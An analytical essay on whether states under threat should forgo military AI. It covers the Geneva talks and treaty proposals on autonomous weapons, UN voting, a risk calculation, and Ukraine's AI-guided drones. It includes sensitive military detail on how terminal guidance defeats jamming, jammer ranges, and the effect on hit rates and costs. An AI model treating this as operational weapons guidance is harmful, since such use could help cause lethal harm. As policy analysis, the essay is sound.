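# Military AI and threatened states: does asking them to go without it put their people at unacceptable risk?

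## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that sorts intelligence reports to guidance that steers a drone onto its target. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss limits on one type, weapons that attack without a human decision. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the latest conference, in November 2026, agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

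Threatened states, meaning those that are under armed attack or in credible danger of it, argue that limits on military AI would leave their people exposed while the attacker ignored the rules. Lithuania, which borders Russia, made a careful version of this argument in its contribution to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's report on governments' views. It asked states to avoid excessive restrictions, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". Lithuania also supports non-binding principles for the responsible use of military AI, so it does not object to every limit.

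The August 2026 article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes a blunter version of the claim from Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". Hoskins is predicting what states will do, which is a separate question from whether they are entitled to do it.

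Cuba has made the same argument about anti-personnel mines. In 2023 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it could not give them up while American hostility lasted, and cited the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Ukraine cites the same right for its military AI. Any state can make this argument about any weapon, so its strength has to depend on the facts of the particular case.

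### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The state faces a credible threat of armed attack.
2. Military AI would reduce the danger to its people by an amount that nothing else available could match.
3. The adversary will not accept the same limit, or will not keep to it.
4. The added danger to the state's people outweighs the harm that the limit would prevent.
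5. A government may not accept that added danger on its people's behalf.

If all five are true, the limit puts the people at unacceptable risk. If one is false, this argument for that conclusion fails.

Ukraine is clearly under threat, but elsewhere a threat often has to be proved, because governments disagree about who threatens whom and nearly all of them describe their own forces as defensive.

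The premise about military advantage requires AI to help more than the alternatives would. AI plausibly does help. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, notes that such weapons can work where an enemy has cut the radio link and can make up for a shortage of soldiers, and that an army can afford to lose them if they are cheap. But other tools may meet some of the same needs. For example, an enemy can jam a drone, using radio noise to cut it off from its operator. According to *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots and global divisions* (2026), Russia and Ukraine have both refined two answers to jamming. One is to let AI choose and attack the target, which leaves no link to jam, and the other is to run a fibre-optic cable from the operator to the drone, which radio noise cannot affect. A state that gives up AI targeting loses little where the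 cable works as well. Elsewhere it loses the difference in effectiveness between the two, which a defender of the claim has to estimate.

A state that faces Russia has good evidence for its claim about the adversary's conduct. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) describes Moscow as opposed to any regulation, binding or voluntary, and *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026) reported in October that Moscow had refused to back an immediate ban. The evidence on China is mixed. Creutz notes that Beijing accepts in principle the "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but continues to develop such weapons. A state that refuses to sign today may sign later, though signing would not prove that it complied.

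Some of the evidence for the harm that a limit would prevent comes from the threatened states themselves. Ukraine told the UN that hasty use of AI with poor target identification could have indiscriminate effects and kill more civilians. It also listed a new arms race and the loss of human control over critical military processes as risks. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes a General Assembly resolution that also cites the risks of miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.

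Some writers reject the weighing altogether. The essay *Banning Autonomous Weapons* argues that security depends on respect for legal principles, and that fully autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful. On that view, a state that breaks those principles to protect itself weakens part of its own protection. This is more persuasive about the long run than as advice to a country under invasion, because that country's respect for the law does not by itself restrain the invader.

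### The main kinds of military AI

The strength of the premises depends on the technology at issue. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have not agreed on a definition, and Creutz classifies systems by the human's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force, one "on the loop" watches and can step in, and one "out of the loop" cannot intervene after activation. Autonomy does not strictly require AI. Creutz gives the example of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built to launch a nuclear attack by following preset steps.

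A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its contribution to the United Nations report, describes tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals into recommendations and predictions. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information counts against it. An officer under time pressure may then approve a strike without really assessing it, and in practice the software would have made the decision.

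Interceptors destroy incoming drones, missiles or aircraft before they strike. They can be autonomous or leave the decision to a person. UNITED24 Media credits Ukraine's interceptor drones with nearly 30 percent of aerial kills and reports a best-case success rate of 95 percent with AI assistance. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a human to verify the target in the final stage.

Interceptors matter to the argument because they protect people most directly and some proposed bans would still allow them. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, and those designed or used to target humans directly. A predictable interceptor that attacks only drones falls under neither ban. A state could accept both bans and keep its air defence, so it cannot cite losing that defence as a reason to refuse them.

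Much of military AI is even further removed from firing weapons. Japan's government told the United Nations that its defence ministry has chosen seven fields for AI, including logistics, cybersecurity and office administration. A treaty on autonomous weapons would still allow AI in most of these fields, whereas a ban on all military AI would prohibit it in all of them.

### What a state may have to give up, and on what terms

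A limit can apply to research, possession or use. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, proposed national moratoria on the development, testing and deployment of autonomous weapons until international talks began. His proposal therefore covered research as well as use. A limit on use alone is much easier for a threatened state to bear, because the state keeps the weapon and can use it if its rival breaks the rules. A state that has given up research may need years to catch up.

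A limit can also cover one type of weapon or many, and be more or less binding. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, criticises what he calls a "ban or bust" mentality. He and a colleague found that policymakers were considering options from binding treaties to political commitments and continued dialogue, while public debate treated a treaty as the only choice.

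A restriction can also be unilateral, reciprocal or imposed. A state accepts a unilateral restriction alone, while rivals accept a reciprocal one together. Other states force an imposed restriction on a country, for instance by refusing to sell it arms. The replies to the United Nations included a warning against "discriminatory export control", which would be an imposed restriction.

The threatened state's argument is strongest against unilateral and imposed limits, since neither restricts the adversary. It fails against a reciprocal limit that the adversary keeps, because it assumes the adversary will not hold back. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns a case in between. The treaty's supporters want a reciprocal limit, but for a country whose only dangerous neighbour does not join, the limit would in effect be unilateral.

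### The arithmetic

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson lists five technical meanings of "risk". One of them shows how the premises fit together. It is the expected value of unwanted events, which is how bad they would be multiplied by how likely they are. The National Academies in the United States illustrate why likelihood matters with two areas open to equally severe hurricanes. The area hit once every 200 years faces a tenth of the risk of the area hit once every 20.

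Applied to a threatened state, the expected loss is the chance of an attack times the loss if the attack comes, plus the harm that the state's own weapons do to others:

expected loss = (chance of attack × deaths if it comes) + deaths among outsiders

The numbers in the following example are invented. They describe no real country.

| Situation | Chance of attack | Deaths if it comes | Expected deaths | With 300 deaths of outsiders |
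|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state has military AI, and so does its rival | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| The state gives it up, the rival keeps it | 8% | 30,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Both give it up | 5% | 18,000 | 900 | 900 |

Leaving aside the last column for now, expected deaths rise by 1,400 if the threatened state gives up the technology alone, and on these figures it is right to refuse. Much of that increase depends on the assumption that a weaker state is more likely to be attacked. If the chance of attack stayed at 5 percent, expected deaths without AI would be 1,500 instead of 2,400. If the state and its rival both give up the technology, expected deaths are 100 lower than if the state keeps it.

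Suppose that the state's weapons also cause 300 expected deaths among outsiders, such as civilians whom a targeting system mistakes for soldiers. The loss with AI rises to 1,300. Giving up AI alone is still far worse, and would stay worse until the deaths of outsiders passed 1,400. But the advantage of the mutual limit grows from 100 lives to 400.

This also changes how much trust a treaty needs. Suppose the state keeps its word and cannot tell whether the rival does. Its expected loss is then an average of 900 and 2,400, weighted by the chance that the rival complies. If only the state's own people count, signing the treaty is better than keeping the weapons when that chance is above roughly 93 percent. If the 300 outsiders count too, about 73 percent is enough. A government that ignores foreign deaths will therefore turn down treaties it would otherwise have reason to sign.

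The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) reported that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by keeping the weapon whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both gave it up. The table doesn't include the expected deaths if the state kept its AI while the rival gave it up, and whether the example fits depends on that figure. If it is below 900, the state would gain by cheating, and a treaty would need inspections or penalties to hold. If it is above 900, perhaps because a lopsided advantage frightens the rival into striking early, the state would have no reason to cheat and would need only confidence that the rival would comply.

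Philosophers made similar calculations during the Cold War, and one of them favoured disarmament. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) restated his comparison of American nuclear deterrence with unilateral nuclear disarmament. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by lives lost, deterrence is then the better policy only if it makes war more than fifteen times less likely, and Lackey did not believe that it did. Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka published criticisms. Reasoning of the same form as the example above can therefore support the opposite advice, as it does here because Lackey estimated that the armed state would suffer the worse war.

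### Why "unacceptable" needs a comparison

Every option in the example carries at least 900 expected deaths, and the government has to choose one, so a figure of 1,000 cannot be called unacceptable without comparing it with the alternatives. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that deciding whether a risk is acceptable means choosing between alternatives, and that no single number can express what a society should accept. They added that the answer often depends on how people define the problem, including which options they consider. Giving up military AI alone looks indefensible if the only other choice is to keep it, but keeping it may no longer be the best choice if a mutual limit or a good substitute is also available.

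The size of the difference matters too. Governments often accept small added dangers for the sake of other goods, and a limit expected to cause ten more deaths should not be judged the same way as one expected to cause 1,400. So a state that calls a risk unacceptable should estimate the added danger and say what it is comparing.

The sum also leaves out occupation and the loss of the state, which people who fear conquest fear as well as death. McMahan (1986) argued for American nuclear disarmament using a principle that does not require counting deaths. Roughly, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase in likelihood is not significantly larger than the decrease. A threatened state can use the same principle to defend its weapons, with conquest as the very bad outcome and targeting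 errors as the lesser one. A supporter of limits may answer that the worst outcome is a war that fast machines start or widen by mistake. Better casualty estimates would not settle this disagreement about which catastrophe to fear most.

The cases bear on different premises. Ukraine's drones are evidence on whether AI does what no other weapon can. Taiwan raises the security dilemma, in which arms that one state buys for defence make its rival feel less safe and may make an attack more likely. People disagree about who counts as threatened in Israel's case and how much the deaths of outsiders weigh. The arms embargo on Bosnia was a limit imposed by others. The nuclear cases concern substitutes for a weapon, chiefly promises from other states, and the landmine ban concerns a treaty that the feared neighbour never joined. The proposals to halt advanced AI are meant to prevent harm that could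 fall on the threatened state's own people. All the cases raise the question of what a government may accept for its people. They also all involve the burden of justification, which is the duty to give sufficient reasons or let the other side's position stand.

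## The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons and how threatened states have voted

States have not yet agreed on a treaty, so what a threatened state would have to give up depends on which proposal they adopt. The two most important texts are a proposal from the Red Cross and a draft by the expert group that met in Geneva under the CCW. Both take the two-tier approach, but the Red Cross proposal would ban more.

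### The Red Cross proposal

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This is a legal problem because international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful, for instance whether the target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement beforehand for every strike it might carry out while active, anywhere in the area it covers. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits.

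The ICRC proposes banning unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, for example because the software goes on learning after activation. It would also ban weapons that target people directly. It considers such attacks especially hard to keep lawful because a person's legal protection can change in moments, as when a soldier surrenders.

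The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover more or less AI depending on how the word "sufficiently" is interpreted. An image-recognition program that stopped learning before deployment may perform reliably in tests even though nobody can fully explain its decisions. A weapon that relied on such a program would be banned only under a strict interpretation. A threatened state has good reason to want the word's meaning settled before it signs.

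For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off, or they would have to destroy or disable themselves where necessary.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes the organisation's proposals as in line with current military practice. The ICRC's position paper supports this, reporting that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. On that evidence, a treaty would take little from today's arsenals. But the ICRC also reports that armies are loosening these constraints and developing swarms. Threatened states worry mainly about weapons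 they expect to need in the next few years, and current practice is a poor guide to how valuable those will be.

The ICRC wants states to act early and cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had widely developed or used such weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the ICRC counts several weapons already in service as autonomous, including mines and the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles.

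### The Geneva draft

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to write "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's Dutch chair developed them in a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session.

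The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the general parameters, such as "tanks in this valley". The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. It would also prohibit using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. Most of this restates states' existing duties, and the draft does not separately ban autonomous weapons that target people.

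The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission through learning in the field, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. These measures are weaker than they look because the draft introduces them with "should" instead of "must".

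The group's final report, adopted in early September 2026, is weaker still. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for late changes. The report no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It keeps a definition, some restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and the principle that compliance requires human control and judgement.

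The chair had already dropped a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Turkey then stated for the record that even the sentences with "must" only reflected duties states already had.

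A state that already obeys the law of war would therefore give up very little by accepting this text. A threatened state that objects to it has to argue either that the text will lead to stricter rules or that the adversary will ignore even the existing law. The ICRC hopes for stricter rules, and in June 2026 it called the chair's draft at the time a robust framework for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026).

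### What each text would mean for four weapons and tools

| System | Red Cross proposal | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor that selects its own targets | Legal within limits | Legal within limits |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator chose | Outside the definition | Outside the definition, unless the drone can also choose targets |
| Loitering munition that searches for people | Illegal | Legal if it can comply with the law of war |
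| Software that recommends targets to a person | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

Several governments wanted to exclude missile defences from the definition. They argued that such systems are defensive, follow fixed rules instead of probabilities, and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The expert group did not accept a definition based on purpose. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An interceptor that selects its own targets therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, but neither text would ban it.

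However, one of the ICRC's limits would bar the use of autonomous weapons where civilians are present. Read literally, it would stop a city from using an interceptor in autonomous mode. The ICRC probably does not intend this, because it cites supervised defences of this kind as examples of existing good practice. A treaty should state clearly that such defences are allowed.

The drone in the second row matters because it can keep attacking after jamming cuts off its operator. The ICRC's definition excludes a weapon that merely locks on to a target a person has already chosen. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the core of the definition. The expert group's chair made a similar distinction. If personnel have picked out a particular formation of vehicles, they have chosen the target, but if they have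 named only a class of targets and the machine decides which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

Delegates disagreed about how much else should matter. One argued, in another United Nations transcript, that the definition should depend on who chooses the target, not on when the strike happens. A drone that can either choose its own target or strike one chosen by its operator is a harder case. Because the group's definition depends on capability, such a drone would probably count as autonomous even when its operator had chosen the target. That would reduce the temptation to relabel weapons, but it would bring many more drones under the treaty. Inspection would still be difficult, because drones that look identical may differ only in their software.

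A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Red Cross would ban one that searches for people on its own, but would still allow an operator to choose a particular soldier and send the drone to attack. The Geneva draft has no such ban. It recommends, but does not require, that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which could exclude people. This is the largest difference between the two texts. It matters most to a country that is short of soldiers and faces mass infantry attacks, because it might want machines that can hold a stretch of front without an operator for each one.

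Neither text covers software that only recommends targets, so a threatened state could accept either one and keep all such software. A treaty based on either text would also do nothing about officers who approve a computer's suggestions without checking them.

### The votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its disarmament committee votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions. The committee's 2023 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), and its 2025 figures come from a later Stop Killer Robots account. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the Assembly's 2023 result and the 2024 results for both the committee and the Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous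 weapons systems* (2025) gives the Assembly's latest result.

| Year | Disarmament committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Support remained at about the same level in 2026, when 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

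The next table compares the votes of eleven states with those of the countries they fear most, using the December 2024 roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

| State | Its vote | Feared state and its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Abstained | Russia: against |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Abstained | Russia: against |
| Poland, Romania | Abstained | Russia: against |
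| Moldova | In favour | Russia: against |
| Israel | Abstained | Iran: abstained |
| South Korea | In favour | North Korea: against |
| Japan | In favour | China: abstained; North Korea: against |
| Armenia | In favour | Azerbaijan: did not vote |

Threatened states do not vote as a bloc, and fear of Russia does not explain how they split. Moldova, which has Russian troops on its territory, voted in favour, as did Finland and Georgia, which both border Russia. Alliances also explain little. Japan and South Korea, which the United States has promised to defend, voted in favour, while Poland, Romania and the Baltic states abstained, although they have a similar guarantee as NATO members.

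These votes are weak evidence of what governments think about a treaty. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States and a few other states had vigorously opposed starting treaty negotiations, so the 2024 resolution only set up consultations in New York, open to all UN members. The United States then voted for it. A state could therefore vote in favour while opposing a treaty, or abstain because it disliked a second forum outside Geneva. Lithuania's warning to the UN about excessive restrictions suggests that its doubts went beyond the choice of forum.

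The 2025 resolution was milder. According to Stop Killer Robots, it called on the CCW's members to finish their work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiation" but did not order more consultations in New York. Eighteen states opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained, and thirteen did so in 2025, so at least five of the eighteen must have voted in favour or stayed away the second time. Some may have voted in favour because the text was milder.

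### Ukraine, Japan and Armenia

Ukraine abstained on 2 December 2024, but it co-sponsored a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the Assembly adopted later that month. In its 2025 submission under that resolution, Ukraine listed several voluntary commitments it supports, including a 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

In the same submission, Ukraine invokes self-defence but also warns that an arms race could lead to fully autonomous weapons. It sees the lack of any international framework to control the spread of AI weapons as a risk. These fears give Ukraine strong reasons to want a reciprocal limit, which is consistent with its refusal to disarm alone.

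Japan has gone further and pledged not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It made this pledge unilaterally despite lying close to China, North Korea and Russia, which is some evidence that a threatened government can responsibly accept such a restriction. But the pledge is narrow, because Japan can still develop weapons in which a person takes part in the decision to kill, as well as AI for all its other military purposes. The same pledge might do much more harm to a country that is already at war and losing contact with its drones because of jamming. In the September 2026 talks, Japan broadly supported the chair's revised draft and South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood, although both had wanted some changes.

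Armenia has recent experience of fighting drones without good defences against them. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders that ethnic Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which carry guided munitions, and Israeli loitering munitions. These weapons destroyed many tanks, artillery pieces and air-defence systems, and the drones' cameras helped Azerbaijan's artillery find targets.

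Azerbaijan had advantages besides drones. It had spent far more than Armenia on its armed forces, it had Turkey's support, and much of the air defence it faced was Soviet-designed and struggled against small drones. Its infantry took Shusha, the hilltop town whose fall effectively ended the war. The drones sped up Armenia's defeat and increased its losses, but it is much less certain that Azerbaijan would have lost without them.

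The war is also poor evidence about autonomous weapons. Human operators chose the TB2's targets, so neither the Red Cross proposal nor the Geneva draft would have covered it. They would have covered the loitering munitions only where the munitions found their own targets. Armenia could have concluded that it needed more drones, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would still have let it buy most of them.

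Armenia voted for the 2024 resolution and co-sponsored the one in 2025, as did Moldova. In Geneva in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed the draft's provisions on human judgement, responsibility and legal review. It regretted that the draft did not address the transfer of autonomous military technology, or the danger that such weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer. The December 2025 draft had contained a rule against transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Armenia did not mention the 2020 war, but its concern about transfers makes sense for a country that lost to an opponent with imported drones.

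### The November 2026 conference

By September 2026, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The conference that had to decide met in Geneva in November. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

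JURIST, a legal news service, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led support for a treaty. None of the seven borders Russia, and a government such as Poland's could fairly reply that these states would bear little of the risk. But halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

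*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate by 2028 a binding protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW). By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement.

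On the last night, supporters gave up the protocol, first for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements and then for one whose legal force states would decide later. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" this instrument and to include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

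The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

Russia and the United States both opposed the mandate. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia had set out its position at a September session, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that existing law already applied to AI weapons and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to decide how. It also argued that discussing the subject outside the CCW, where it has a veto, would be counterproductive.

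### Whether the adversary would accept the same limits

For countries that fear Russia, the conference is strong evidence that Russia will not accept new limits soon. It would not even agree to negotiate them, so a treaty its neighbours joined elsewhere would in effect limit them but not Russia.

A protocol made within the CCW is different, because members cannot adopt it against Russia's will. Ukraine and its neighbours therefore have little reason to fear that the talks in 2027 and 2028 will produce rules that Russia has rejected. Russia could still let a protocol pass and then decline to join it, or join and cheat. Those risks justify waiting for Russia to ratify and demanding inspections, but they do not justify opposing the talks.

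Løvold concludes that supporters will have to seek binding rules outside the CCW. Such a treaty could go ahead without Russia and the United States, and its drafters could reduce the risk to threatened states. For example, the treaty could restrict its members only in wars with one another, or take effect for a state only once particular rivals had joined. Either clause would answer much of the objection about a lawless adversary, but the treaty would then give no protection in the wars where people most need it, such as Russia's war against Ukraine.

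Other threatened states face adversaries whose positions are less clear. China, which worries Japan and Taiwan, abstained in 2024. In September 2026 it supported the "continuous development of rules" through consensus. North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. Azerbaijan did not vote, but Turkey, which supplied many of its drones in 2020, told the expert group that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

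Armenia's interest in transfers suggests another way a treaty could help a threatened state. Even if the adversary refuses to sign, its suppliers might, and a ban on exports would then make some weapons harder for the adversary to obtain. This would be of limited help against Russia, which produces drones on a large scale itself. It could help much more against a country that imports its most advanced weapons, if the main exporters joined. Two of them, Turkey and Israel, abstained in 2024.

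## Ukraine's AI-guided drones: what would be given up

Ukraine has used AI-guided drones in combat since at least 2024, so its experience is a good test of the second premise of the threatened state's argument, that military AI reduces the danger to a country's people more than anything else could. Most of the evidence concerns small attack drones whose software takes over for the last part of the flight, after a person has chosen the target. The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva draft would not restrict most of these drones. There is much less evidence about drones that find their own targets, which are the ones a treaty would restrict.

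### How terminal guidance works

The most common Ukrainian attack drones are small quadcopters that carry explosives and a camera. The pilot watches the camera's picture and steers the drone into the target, which is why soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She describes cheap modules that add "terminal guidance", which means that software flies the final approach. A strike goes like this:

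1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target.
2. On finding one, such as a moving truck, the pilot flips a switch. The software draws a red box around the truck and takes over the controls.
3. One algorithm tracks the truck from frame to frame, and another flies the drone towards it.
4. Near the truck, a Russian jammer cuts the radio link. The drone flies on and hits the truck without the pilot.

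Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who loses contact with the drone at that distance will probably miss. If the software has already locked on to the target from further away, the jammer has little effect.

Guidance also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, and the picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. However, Bondar's interviewees expected the software to hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest.

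### Drones that choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person still decides what to attack. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and a human operator makes the final decision on the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) also found that people remained in the loop for most uses of AI.

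Ukraine has gone further in tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until the summer of 2026, said in an interview that a drone with no radio link had chosen its own targets in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, and that nobody was mass-producing it yet (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fedorov had run the ministry, so his account is good evidence that the strikes took place, but he gave no results to show how well they worked.

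Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an earlier test that Kyiv has not confirmed. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in about mid-2024, ten drones searched for Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar and killed them without any human decision. The Red Cross proposal would ban such drones because they target people.

Another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it without a link to the pilot. This does not show how often Ukrainian units use it that way. The Hornet would probably count as autonomous under the Geneva draft,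 but Ukraine could still keep it for attacks that comply with the law of war.

### Hit rates and cost per hit

Bondar's interviewees estimated that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. However, the figures do not come from a controlled trial, and some of the companies sell the technology.

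Success rates depend heavily on the pilot's skill. Operators at the front told Bondar that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, said AI guidance raises the success rate from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. The two accounts agree closely about guided drones but differ about unguided ones, perhaps because Kirichenko's unguided figure describes better pilots.

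Later reports are consistent with these estimates but add little. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reported that the first ten launches with a module called the TFL-1 all hit their targets. Even with a hit rate of 80 percent, ten hits in a row would happen about one time in ten. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and says there was "absolutely no way" to do it without AI.

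The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* lists a drone with the TFL-1 module at $448. Bondar puts the module at $50 to $100, so the same drone without it would cost roughly $350 to $400.

| Pilot and guidance | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no AI guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 | $1,700–4,000 |
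| Highly skilled pilot, no AI guidance | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $700–1,300 |
| AI guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $560–640 |

On these figures, AI guidance makes a hit about three to seven times cheaper for an ordinary pilot. For the best pilots, it could cut the cost by as little as a tenth. This estimate counts only the cost of the drones and treats all hits as equal, although a skilled pilot who hits a tank's weak point does more damage than software that hits the tank anywhere.

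The saving in people probably matters more than the saving in money. To score 100 hits, ordinary pilots would need 500 to 1,000 flights without guidance and fewer than 150 with it. Each flight keeps a crew within reach of Russian weapons, and both armies hunt drone crews. Training is also much shorter, since a soldier can learn to use the guidance functions in half an hour to a day. But terminal guidance still needs a pilot for every drone, and one person could send out many at once only if the drones found their own targets.

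### What could replace AI guidance

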